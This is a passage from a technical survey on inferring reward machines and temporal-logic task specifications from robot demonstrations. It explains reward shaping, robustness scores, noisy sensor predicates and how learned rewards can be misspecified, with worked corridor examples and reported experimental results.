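Most of those pairs eliminate no machines that other pairs haven't already eliminated. A second version of the method therefore starts with short histories and asks only about selected longer ones:

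1. Take a sample of the machines that still fit.
2. Look for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same state.
3. For each pair, count how many sampled machines send both histories to the same node and how many send them to different nodes. Prefer pairs that split the sample evenly.
4. Ask for the demonstrator's action probabilities after the 250 best pairs. If the probabilities differ, discard every machine that sends both histories to the same node.
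5. Increase the length and repeat until the remaining machines differ only in their names.

For example, suppose 100 machines remain and 50 of them send both histories in a pair to the same node. If the demonstrator behaves differently after the two histories, those 50 are wrong. If the demonstrator behaves the same way, all 100 remain.

In the patrol task, the search started with 1,152 solutions at length 6. With samples of 200 machines, it found the true machine and labels by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. When the learner asked about random pairs instead, an average of 378 solutions remained at length 13. Choosing the pairs reduced the memory needed to store them from about 25 gigabytes to 0.15 gigabytes, and the total computing time from about two hours to one.

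In the warehouse task, more than 150,000 solutions fitted the histories of length 3, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 machines, all 15 trials succeeded by length 12. Asking about random pairs had almost no success, even by length 20.

These questions are easier for a program to answer than for a person, because each one asks for the probabilities of all the actions after a particular sequence of states. In the patrol task, increasing the length from 6 to 13 allows up to 1,750 pairs of histories. To estimate the probabilities from a human demonstrator, someone would have to recreate each history many times and watch what the person does. Roy and Huang's teacher, by comparison, gave about six yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers describe their work as a foundational step and note that it assumes discrete states and access to the demonstrator's exact policy.

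### From an exact policy to a handful of demonstrations

The guarantee on history length also assumes that the learner knows the exact policy, but a handful of demonstrations gives only a rough estimate. The following illustration shows the probability that a maximum-entropy demonstrator in the corridor goes left from M, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Stage of the task | Quite random ($\lambda = 1$) | More careful ($\lambda = 0.1$) |
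|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Waiting for B | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Done | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Shehab and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ to generate the data for the patrol and block-stacking examples above. The learner can tell 0.56 from 0.50 immediately if it has exact probabilities, but with recordings it would need about 1,000 visits to M at each of the two stages for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

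The careful demonstrator's behaviour is easier to interpret. Suppose five people all go left at first and right after visiting A. If their preference had not changed, the chance of such a clean split would be only 1 in 126, so the learner can conclude that A leads to a new node. Now suppose that three of the five go left from M after completing the task. This does not differ significantly from either earlier stage at the 5% level, so the learner has no firm evidence for a third node.

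Careful demonstrators also leave more of the machine untested. There is a 58% chance that none of the five goes to B first, which would leave the learner with no evidence about how reaching B before A affects the machine.

#### What larger sets of demonstrations recovered

To work from recordings, Shehab and colleagues count how often the demonstrator took each action after each history. They treat two histories as different only if their action frequencies differ by more than sampling error would explain. Some of these judgements will still be wrong, so they replace the SAT problem with weighted MaxSAT, which can ignore some of the pairs of histories.

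They tested this on simulated demonstrations of two block-stacking tasks, with 20 steps each. The table shows how many machines still fitted the data. The best possible number is 2, the true machine and a renamed copy:

| Demonstrations | Stack in order | Stack in order, avoiding a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | not reported | 40 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | not reported |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
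| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the first task, the wrong machine that remained until the last row differed from the true one in a single transition. The wrong machine returned to an earlier node if the first configuration reappeared after the second, so the robot would have to repeat the second configuration.

The error in the other task is more worrying. When the demonstrator reaches the forbidden configuration after the first sub-goal, the wrong machine that the learner could not rule out stays at the same node, while the true machine moves to a node where the demonstrator no longer has any preference. To distinguish the two, the learner needs demonstrations that reach the forbidden configuration and then return to one particular arrangement of blocks. The demonstrator moves at random after reaching the forbidden configuration, so this sequence is rare, and a million demonstrations did not contain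 enough examples of it.

However, 1,000 demonstrations reduced the choice to two distinct machines, and a person could inspect both and reject the wrong one. This use of the method is more realistic than waiting for enough data to determine every transition.

Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recorded sequences, each 22 steps long, of real water-deprived mice in a maze. With a limit of two nodes, the method found a single machine, in which a mouse first goes to the water and then explores the maze or returns home. This agrees with earlier studies of the same behaviour, but nobody knows the mice's true reward machine, and the two-node limit ruled out a third stage in advance. The recordings were too sparse for the reward-fitting step. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were 0, so the researchers raised every value below 0.05 to 0.05.

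### Scoring whole machines

A learner can propose a complete reward machine, calculate how a demonstrator would act under it, and compare this with all the recordings together. This combines evidence from different states and histories, so the learner doesn't have to estimate a separate set of probabilities for every history.

In the corridor, for instance, the careful demonstrator goes left at the start with probability 0.90 if the task is "A, then B", and 0.50 if it is "A and B in either order". After the first visit to A, the demonstrator behaves the same way under both tasks. Five demonstrations that go left and then straight to B therefore favour the fixed order by about 19 to 1. If the demonstrator acts quite randomly, with $\lambda = 1$, the same five favour it by only 1.8 to 1.

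*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) takes this approach. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$, where $Q$ is the best expected return after that action and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. Its prior favours simple machines by giving each transition a 0.6 probability of staying at the same node and a 0.75 probability of giving zero reward.

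Even small problems have millions of possible machines, so the method searches by simulated annealing. It starts from a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards. It always accepts a change that makes the machine more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, to avoid getting stuck. If the data are $k$ times less likely under the new machine and the prior is equal, the chance of acceptance is $k^{-1/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, making it more selective. Early versions that changed one transition at a time got stuck, so the search now makes large changes at first and smaller ones later.

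| Task | Nodes | Recorded runs | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and drying off if wet | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to an office without hitting decorations | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with strong coffee worth twice as much as weak | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the demonstrator in the coffee tasks because the demonstrator made random mistakes, while the learner fully optimised the inferred reward. In the third task, both kinds of coffee complete the delivery, so a pass-or-fail formula for delivery would treat them the same, whereas a reward machine can reward one more than the other.

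Topper and colleagues helped the search considerably by giving it the exact number of nodes and the set of possible reward values, and by keeping the best-scoring machine from three runs. They then tested the learned policy on the same grid that had produced the demonstrations. High rewards there show that the machine leads to good behaviour on that map, but a machine with a wrong transition could score just as well if the best route never uses that transition.

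They chose not to run the 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues as a comparison. That method requires working out which candidate tasks are stricter than others, which would have taken weeks or months with millions of candidates. They also didn't compare their method with DISS, which searches for automata without a fixed list of candidates.

### Getting the structure from somewhere else

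#### Asking a teacher about the order

In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner gets the automaton by asking a teacher questions. It then uses the demonstrations to train a neural network that represents the reward over the product process.

The questions follow Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*. The learner asks whether particular sequences of sub-goals complete the task, and occasionally proposes a whole automaton for the teacher to confirm or correct. Two histories lead to different nodes if some continuation completes the task after one but not after the other. In the corridor, visiting B completes the task after a visit to A but not at the start, so A must lead to a new node. Shehab and colleagues reason similarly, but from the demonstrator's actions instead of a teacher's answers.

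A few accept-or-reject answers from a teacher can replace a very large number of demonstrations. According to Topper and colleagues, Memarian and colleagues also showed that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning without memory does badly on such tasks, often earning no reward at all. The teacher must already know what counts as success and be able to spot an error in a proposed automaton. Since the teacher only accepts or rejects, the learner can't find out from the answers that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak.

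#### Drawing the machine by hand

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach To Inverse Reinforcement Learning With Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) starts from a machine that a designer has drawn without knowing the reward values. For the corridor, the designer could draw the three nodes and write $x$ for reaching A, $y$ for then reaching B and $z$ for each extra move. The method uses a few expert demonstrations to find the most likely values, based on how well the completed machine distinguishes the demonstrations from other executions.

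Zhou and Li report that the learned machines made training much more efficient on complex tasks and worked well in differently arranged environments. This makes the approach a good choice for someone like the warehouse manager, who already knows the order. But demonstrations can't correct mistakes in the machine's structure. For example, if the designer of the recharging robot's machine forgets the node for "wet", no choice of values will make the robot dry off only when it needs to.

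#### Finding sub-goals in camera images

*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents a method for inferring a reward machine from camera images of demonstrations, without predefined predicates. The method groups the images into sub-goals and learns the machine's structure at the same time. Baert et al. report that, on vision-based manipulation tasks, the inferred machine captured the task's structure and a robot trained with it learned an optimal policy.

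Shehab and colleagues object that this work is limited to reaching a single goal, and that its simple machine mainly gives the robot more frequent rewards. Physics alone can fix the order of the steps in such tasks, as with Puranic and colleagues' cube, so success there doesn't show that the method could learn the drying rule.

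## Training a policy on the learned task

The formula or machine defines the task, but the robot still has to learn how to do it. It usually learns by reinforcement learning on the product process, so its policy can depend on how far the task has progressed. How a designer turns the formula into a reward affects how fast the robot learns, and sometimes which policy is best.

### One reward at success

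The simplest conversion gives a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches its accepting node and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is then its probability of completing the task.

Discounting adds a preference for speed, which can change the best policy. Suppose one route takes three moves and works 80% of the time, while another takes ten moves and always works. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first is worth 0.65 and the second 0.39, so the robot chooses the first. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adopts an existing scheme that discounts less while the task is unfinished. With a factor of 0.99 before completion, the values become 0.78 and 0.91, so the robot chooses the second.

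A single reward makes learning slow. Olivieri and colleagues note that goals written as formulas tend to produce rare rewards. A robot moving at random completes the three-move corridor task once in eight tries. If a task has five sub-goals and the robot has a 10% chance of reaching each one by chance, it succeeds once in 100,000 tries, and until then it has no reward to learn from.

Toro Icarte and colleagues learn more from each move without changing the reward. Because the learner has access to the machine, it can compute the reward that the same move would have earned at every other node. When the robot steps from M to B before visiting A, the learner also records that this step would have completed the task after a visit to A. In two grid worlds, this method learned much faster than ordinary learning on the product process.

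### Paying for sub-goals

Another remedy is to reward progress along the way. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* reports a test in which an agent had to pick up a key and then open a door, on grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. One agent received a reward only for opening the door. The other also saw the reward machine's current node and received the rewards attached to its transitions. On the largest grid, episodes lasted 926 steps on average for the first agent and 27 for the second. The averages and spreads are consistent with the first agent succeeding in one of its five training runs on that grid and in all five on the 7 × 7 grid. The second agent had both a memory and extra rewards, so the test doesn't show which helped.

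Rewards for sub-goals can also teach the wrong behaviour. In the corridor, suppose the robot gets 1 for completing the task, which ends the episode, and an extra 0.5 each time it enters A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are as follows:

| Behaviour | 1 at completion only | Plus 0.5 at every entry to A | Plus 0.5 at the first visit to A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, right | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
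| One extra trip to A, then finish | 0.66 | 1.56 | 1.16 |
| Back and forth between M and A forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0.50 |

With the bonus at every entry, going back and forth forever earns twice as much as finishing. To see when this happens, consider a robot at M that has already been to A. It can earn 1 immediately by going right. If it visits A once more first, it earns the bonus $b$ and receives the 1 two moves later, for a total of $b + \gamma^2$. The extra trip pays if

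$$b > 1 - \gamma^2,$$

which is 0.19 here. The same comparison applies after every trip, so a robot that gains from one extra trip gains most by never finishing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, any bonus above about 0.02 is enough. And if the robot earned 0.5 for every step spent at A, it could push against the end wall and collect a return of 5.

An agent rewarded for progress towards a goal may never learn to reach it. *ELLA* (2021) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave an agent a bonus for every step towards a goal but no penalty for moving away. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two cells could yield a reward of about 2, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal. The agent did not learn the task in any of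 their 20 training runs with this bonus.

#### Paying on the forward transition

The corridor's loop disappears if the agent gets the bonus for the automaton's transition from $u_0$ to $u_1$. This transition happens only once, so a second trip to A earns nothing and delays the final reward. The last column of the table shows that finishing directly is then best. *RLAF* (2025) uses this kind of reward, giving 5 for each sub-goal completed in the right order and 10 at the end.

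The fix works only if the machine never returns to an earlier state. The machine for the recharging task can do so, so if the robot earned a bonus for drying off, it could walk in and out of the water to collect the bonus repeatedly.

Even a bonus that the robot can collect only once may change the best policy. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. One coffee machine is two moves away, with ten more moves to the office. Another is six moves away, with four more to the office. With a single reward of 1 at delivery, the second machine gives the higher discounted return, 0.39 compared with 0.31. With an extra 0.5 for picking up the coffee, the first gives the higher return, 0.76 compared with 0.68. Toro Icarte and colleagues found the same problem in a method that trains a separate policy for each transition. The method learned quickly at first but settled on policies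 that went to the nearest coffee machine even when this made the whole trip longer.

A robot can also get stuck at a sub-goal even when finishing the task would clearly earn more reward. In another test in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A, then to region B, where it had to stay. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some of the ten training runs never got past A and ended with total rewards of around 800. The researchers then added an STL rule that ends the episode if the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row. With the rule, every run reached about 3,000. The rule doesn't affect a cart that completes the task, so it reduces the reward for waiting without changing the best policy.

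### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping offers a general guarantee against such loops. The designer gives every state of the product process a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

to the reward for each move. Over an execution of $T$ moves, all the intermediate potentials cancel, and the additions contribute

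$$\gamma^T \Phi(\text{last state}) - \Phi(\text{first state}).$$

If the last potential is 0, only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For executions that never end, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to 0, so the ranking doesn't change either. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general theorem in 1999.

If the potential in the corridor is 0.5 at $u_1$ and 0 at the other two nodes, the first visit to A earns 0.45, each further move before reaching B loses 0.05, and completing the task earns 0.5 instead of 1. The quickest solution returns $0.45 - 0.045 + 0.405 = 0.81$, as it did without shaping. A robot that goes back and forth forever earns 0.45 at A, but its later losses also add up to 0.45 after discounting, so its total return is 0.

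The two corridor machines that Shehab and colleagues' method could not tell apart differ only by a shaping term of this kind, with a potential of 1 at $u_1$. Because such a term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it is harmless to add during training, but demonstrations of that policy cannot show whether the original reward included it.

#### Failure nodes

The guarantee requires every state that can end an episode to have potential 0, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to Grześ. These states include failures, so the designer can't give a failure node a lower potential than a success node.

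Toro Icarte and colleagues encountered this problem with a method that calculates potentials automatically from the reward machine. It calculates the reward still available from each node, assuming each transition takes one move, and uses the negative of that number as the potential. Entering any final node then brings an immediate positive reward. In their coffee task, the robot gets 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure. Success still has the higher return, but an inexperienced robot may take a while to learn this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect on a grid with lava, where a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

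The automatic potentials can also drop when the robot reaches a sub-goal. In the corridor they are −0.9 at $u_0$ and −1 at $u_1$, so the robot earns 0.09 for each move that doesn't reach A and 0 for the move that does. The best policy is still "left, right, right", but the immediate reward is higher for staying away from A.

#### Whether shaping speeds up learning

Two rewards with the same best policy can differ greatly in how fast a robot learns from them. The evidence on shaping is mixed:

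- In Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid worlds, automatic shaping helped ordinary learning and learning with reused moves. In a continuous world where the agent had to touch coloured balls in order, it made every method worse when one network had to learn all the tasks.
- *RECREG* (2026) reports tests in which shaping over automaton nodes made training unstable. In one case the agent ended up with the safest possible policy, which earned no reward at all.
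- On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance did no better than no shaping.

Shaping over nodes alone often works poorly, probably because the node changes only when the robot reaches a sub-goal, so the potential contains no information about which way to move. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) uses a potential that takes both the robot's state and its node and estimates the remaining distance. The paper also proves that the best policy under this shaped reward still has the highest probability of completing the task.

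If the robot is unsure which node it is at, it can average the nodes' potentials, weighting each by the probability of being there, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* does. When the corridor detector gives a 0.86 probability that the robot has reached A, the potential is 0.43 instead of 0.5, so the robot gets slightly less reward for an uncertain visit.

### Robustness and graded scores

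STL robustness gives a robot feedback even when the robot fails, but the policy with the highest average score may not be the one that succeeds most often. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, while another scores 2 in 40% of episodes and −0.5 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.5, but violates the formula in 60% of episodes. Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for maximising the probability of success instead.

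Robustness also depends on the whole execution, so a policy needs some memory to use it. Bozkurt and colleagues built a reward machine from the STL formula, with clocks that track deadlines. They compared agents trained with this machine to agents that received the robustness score as a reward. The latter had either a record of the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements or a recurrent network that learns which information to keep.

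The tests used five simulated control problems, including a cart and several robot arms. The first task was a version of the corridor, in which a position $x$ had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. The second task also required a return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target.

On the first task, agents with the reward machine quickly learned to succeed every time, and they outperformed the other agents on every problem except one robot arm. Adding the deadline made the other agents much worse, but the reward machine still produced perfect or nearly perfect policies. The agents differed in both reward and memory, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A more informative test compared two versions of the machine, one with pass-or-fail predicates and one that also used the margin by which each predicate held. Success rates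 were similar, but the graded version usually satisfied the formula by a wider margin.

Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that any policy with a return of 1, the maximum, is certain to satisfy the formula. A policy earns that return only if it gets the full reward at every step. A task like "A, then B" gives no reward until the robot reaches B, so no policy for that task can earn a return of 1.

#### Graded reward monitors

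Adalat and Belardinelli use LTL formulas whose predicates can be partly true. "Balanced", for example, is 1 when a pole is upright and falls gradually to 0 as it tips. A monitor tracks the largest and smallest values needed to evaluate the formula, and gives the formula's current value as a reward at every step.

They compared graded monitors with pass-or-fail monitors and handwritten rewards in 12 environments. The measure was how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training, so it reflects both speed and final quality. Four of the results show the range:

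| Environment | Handwritten reward | Pass-or-fail monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Taxi (picking up and delivering a passenger) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the pass-or-fail one in 11 of the 12 environments, all except Frozen Lake. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor guide in small grids because it ignores obstacles. The handwritten reward was clearly ahead of both monitors in most environments. The measure used to compare the monitors may favour the graded one. In the pole-balancing environment, for instance, it averages the same two quantities that the graded monitor rewards.

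A graded reward at every step can bring back the problem seen in the corridor. If completing the task ends the episode with a reward of 1, a robot can earn more by never finishing, because a partial score of 0.2 held forever adds up to a discounted total of 2.

### Using the demonstrations again

When success is rare, demonstrations can help at this stage too, because they give the learner examples of success before it has any of its own. The learner can run each demonstration through the automaton to label every step with the right node, so the demonstrations don't need to include the nodes.

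In *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, Li, Ma and Belta (2018) combined this with a robustness reward for leaving the current node. In the one-dimensional corridor, a robot that hasn't yet visited A gets 0.25 at A and −0.75 at M. After it visits A, the reward depends on its distance from B instead. The quickest solution has a higher return (−0.22) than going back and forth to A (about −10.8). However, the reward can still change which policy is best. For example, if failure ended the episode, a robot far from its next sub-goal might learn to fail to avoid further penalties.

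The experiments used one arm of a Baxter robot, which had to touch a red, a green and a blue disk, in a fixed order for one task and in any order for the other. For each task, people guided the arm by hand through 50 demonstrations of about 12 seconds each. The robot first copied these demonstrations, then practised in simulation, mixing recorded steps with its own and gradually giving less weight to copying. Training episodes also started from random nodes, so the robot could practise reaching the blue disk before it had learned to reach the other two.

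| Training method | Average steps, fixed order | Average steps, any order |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton with demonstrations | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| Automaton without demonstrations | 35.7 | 34.1 |
| Handwritten reward with demonstrations | 100 | 93.2 |
| Handwritten reward without demonstrations | 99.6 | 95.5 |

Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, so the agents with handwritten rewards almost always ran out of time. Demonstrations made learning with the automaton much faster and steadier, but the final policies were no quicker. The policies also worked on the real robot without further training.

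The handwritten reward was a weak baseline. It depended on which disks the arm had already touched, but the policy did not have that information. In the fixed-order task, touching a disk out of order also reduced the reward by 2 at every step for the rest of the episode, although doing so does not violate the formula.

#### Cutting demonstrations into pieces

Demonstrations of an endless task, such as driving laps of a track, have to stop somewhere, and a robot that simply imitates a short recording may learn to stay near the place where it finishes. Fan and Zhu, in *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, address this with a method called TiLoIL. For these tasks, the automaton accepts an execution that visits an accepting node again and again. TiLoIL splits both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts wherever they visit an accepting node, so each piece becomes an example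 of how to reach the next visit or how not to reach it.

For each node, a neural network learns to distinguish states in pieces that got further from states in pieces that got stuck there or failed. If $f$ is the network's output, $k$ the number of stages already completed and $N$ the total, the reward is

$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh(f)}{N}.$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every state in a later stage has a higher reward than any state in an earlier one. To stop the robot from lingering, TiLoIL also fixes the value of an accepting node at $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that has not yet reached B can earn at most 0.67 per move, or a discounted total of 6.7 if it never gets there, while reaching B is worth 10.

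Fan and Zhu tested TiLoIL on nine simulated tasks, with five demonstrations per task and ten training runs per method. The tasks included lining up three cubes in order with a robot arm and guiding a four-legged robot through two zones. On a circular driving track, the learned policy completed three to four laps in 500 steps, while the other methods struggled to complete one. Three of those were imitation methods that used the same five demonstrations, but some of the others had none.

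In tests without the cutting, the robot couldn't learn to drive laps or do repeated front flips. Using one network for all stages slowed learning on every task tested except the flips, where it worked better. Fan and Zhu found that, with separate networks, an attempt that barely got the robot onto its back legs counted as a success for that stage, even though it lacked the momentum for the next flip.

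More demonstrations, up to 111 on the driving track, made little difference on most tasks. All the demonstrations came from policies that the researchers had trained on detailed rewards, not from people, as in Puranic and colleagues' robot tasks. TiLoIL rewards a robot for resembling its demonstrators, and Fan and Zhu say it is not designed for inefficient demonstrations.

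## How a learned reward comes to be wrong

Better training helps a robot earn more reward, but it can't correct an error in the reward. The reward may leave out a requirement or add one that nobody wanted. Its predicates may not match what the person meant, or it may let the robot make up for failing one requirement by doing better on another. The reward may also be wrong because it was inferred from the demonstrations using an inaccurate model of how people choose.

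### Missing and invented requirements

A requirement missing from the learned reward, such as a rule that the demonstrations never tested, does no harm until the robot can gain by breaking it. The robot takes the easier route as soon as it finds one, as the cube-placing robot did when it dragged the cube. Its return under the learned reward stays high, so the training record doesn't show the problem.

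A requirement that the learner wrongly infers usually leads to wasted effort, such as waiting for a fork before placing a spoon. It can also make the task impossible. For example, if the learner picks up the accidental rule "be at A after one move", a robot that starts two moves away at B can't satisfy it. Every policy then earns 0 under a pass-or-fail reward, so the robot has no basis for preferring any action. People are more likely to notice this kind of error, though they may blame the training instead of the reward.

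### Predicates that don't match what the person meant

A formula can be right while the detector for one of its predicates is wrong. On the coloured grid, brown tiles dry the robot. If someone paints part of the ordinary floor brown, the colour sensor reports a drying tile there, the automaton moves from "wet" to "dry", and the robot collects the full reward for charging while it is still wet.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a similar case, in which a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The robot's reward machine describes this task correctly, but the robot can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. It has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold, and for one cell of pyrite the estimate is 60%.

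They compared three ways of using such estimates:

- The naive method treats anything at or above 50% as gold. The robot often dug up the nearby pyrite and went straight to the depot.
- Independent updating keeps a probability for each node and treats every dig as a new chance. The robot dug in the same cell again and again.
- The third method allows for the fact that repeated digs in one cell give the same metal. The robot dug in several different cells, which really does improve its chances.

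The second method goes wrong because it treats repeated digs in the same cell as independent chances of finding gold. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, the method puts the probability of having found some after $k$ digs at $1 - 0.7^k$. This is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten, but the true probability is still 30%. The 51% would be correct for one dig in each of two cells with independent 30% chances.

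The same error appeared in a test where a robot had to make sure three kitchen chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a 1 in 3 chance of being done already, but the robot could find out only by entering the kitchen. With independent updating, it often stayed in the foyer while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. If it counts ten moments in the foyer as ten separate chances, a 1 in 3 probability rises to 98%.

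In a driving test, the naive robot often reversed through a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so the light was out of view, and the naive method could not represent the resulting uncertainty. A better image classifier would not fix this, because the light would still be out of view.

All these robots trained with correct rewards, which Li and colleagues assume are available during training. A robot that learns from demonstrations usually has to calculate its reward from the detector's output, which makes the problem worse. If its reward is the increase in its estimated progress and it treats repeated digs as independent, digging ten times in the doubtful cell can give it 0.97 of the reward for finding gold.

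The third method came close to the results of a robot with perfect labels. Except in the mining task, it used a neural network that predicts the node from the whole history. To train that network, the researchers needed 2,000 episodes per task, labelled with the correct node at every step. Li and colleagues warn that there may be too little data on rare transitions, and a safety rule may depend on those.

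#### Learning a machine from noisy labels

An accurate sensor can still give many false alarms. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both at a coffee machine and elsewhere. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, there is only a 65% chance that it is at a coffee machine when the sensor fires, because it is far more likely to be in one of the other 106 cells to begin with. A robot that takes 50 steps away from the coffee machines has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, which would send a robot with an ordinary reward machine to the office without coffee.

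The paper's method, Prob-IRM, learns a machine from such records as the robot practises:

1. Convert each sensor reading into a probability, as in the coffee example.
2. Draw several definite records from each uncertain one.
3. Look for a small machine that explains these records, with a lower penalty for failing to explain a doubtful record than a reliable one.
4. After each episode, compare the machine's estimate of success or failure with what really happened. If the average error becomes too large, learn a new machine.

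In grid worlds and a continuous world with moving balls, Prob-IRM did about as well as methods that had a correct, hand-drawn machine, and better than a recurrent network.

Besides demonstrations, the method needs a reliable signal at the end of each episode showing whether the robot succeeded or failed, for example from a human supervisor. Like the independent method, it updates its probabilities one step at a time, so a sensor that repeatedly makes the same error in the same place could mislead it. The signal at the end would at least show that something was wrong.

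Like other learners that tolerate noise, Prob-IRM can lose a rare rule. To reduce this risk, it generates extra examples from its current machine, which help it keep paths that the robot has stopped using but can't preserve a rule that the machine never contained.

Other researchers have removed the hand-written labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) puts conditions on the raw observations directly into the machine's transitions, and its methods matched the results of existing reward machine methods. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains a detector and an automaton together to predict the rewards a robot receives. This method generally did better than recurrent networks on navigation tasks with coordinate or image inputs, but Dewidar and Umili gave it the correct number of symbols.

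Dewidar and Umili's method also needs observed rewards, which demonstrations don't contain. Nothing in its training teaches it a distinction that never affected the reward during practice. If every brown tile in practice dried the robot, the learned symbol could mean "brown" or "drying", and the difference would first matter on a painted floor.

### Requirements traded against each other

A reward that adds up scores lets a robot make up for breaking one requirement by doing very well on another, much as a shorter route made up for the lava penalty on the grid. The VS − λ ES score of Puranic and colleagues is meant to limit this. VS is the sum of the robustness scores, and ES is the sum of the gaps between them. In the following illustration, the first score is for reaching a charger quickly and the second for keeping clear of obstacles:

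| Execution | Scores | VS | ES | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, but too close to an obstacle | [1, −0.1] | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| Slower and safe | [0.3, 0.3] | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0.2, the fast execution has the higher total even though it violates the clearance requirement. The totals are equal when $0.9 - 1.1\lambda = 0.6$, so the safe execution has the higher total only if λ is above about 0.27.

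A larger λ makes such trades harder but doesn't rule them out. At λ = 0.9, an execution with scores of [1, −0.01] totals 0.081, which still beats the 0.080 total for [0.04, 0.04]. With two requirements, an execution that violates one can have a positive total if the size of the violation is less than $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ times the other score. That fraction is 0.67 at λ = 0.2 and 0.05 at λ = 0.9.

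With three requirements, a large λ causes a new problem. If the scores are $a \ge b \ge c$, the total is

$$(1 - 2\lambda)\,a + b + (1 + 2\lambda)\,c.$$

When λ is above 0.5, improving the best score lowers the total. At λ = 0.9, [0.5, 0.5, 0.5] has a total of 1.5, but [1, 0.5, 0.5] has only 1.1. Puranic and colleagues point out that minimising ES alone would rank [−1, −1, −1] above [−1, 2, −1], which they consider undesirable. But their combined score also ranks [−1, −1, −1] higher when λ is above 0.5. This problem didn't arise in their reaching and cube-placing tasks, which used λ = 0.9, because each task had only two formulas.

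#### What it costs to forbid the trade

Joining the requirements with "and" prevents the robot from trading safety for speed. The safe execution then passes, and the fast one fails however fast it is. But a pass-or-fail reward gives the robot no credit for getting close. Executions with scores of [1, −0.1] and [−1, −1] both earn 0, so the robot can't tell that the first needs only a small correction.

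The STL score for "and" is the lower of the two scores, so it does distinguish −0.1 from −1. But when a robot improves from [−1, −1] to [1, −1], its score stays at −1 even though it has learned to reach the charger quickly.

Ending the episode at the first violation of a hard requirement creates a different problem, because a robot that keeps hitting an obstacle near the start never practises the rest of the route.

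One compromise is to keep the graded score and add a bonus for meeting every requirement. With two scores of at most 1 and λ = 0.2, an execution that violates a requirement has a total below 0.8, while one that satisfies both has a total of at least 0. A bonus of 0.8 therefore ranks every successful execution above every failed one, and failed attempts still give the robot useful feedback.

But this ordering applies only to single executions, so averaging over episodes is still a problem with the bonus, as it is with plain robustness. A policy that scores [1, 1] in 90% of episodes and [1, −0.5] in the rest averages 2.54, while one that always scores [0.3, 0.3] averages only 1.4. If a violation in one episode out of ten is unacceptable, the designer has to limit the probability of violations directly.

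### A wrong model of the demonstrator

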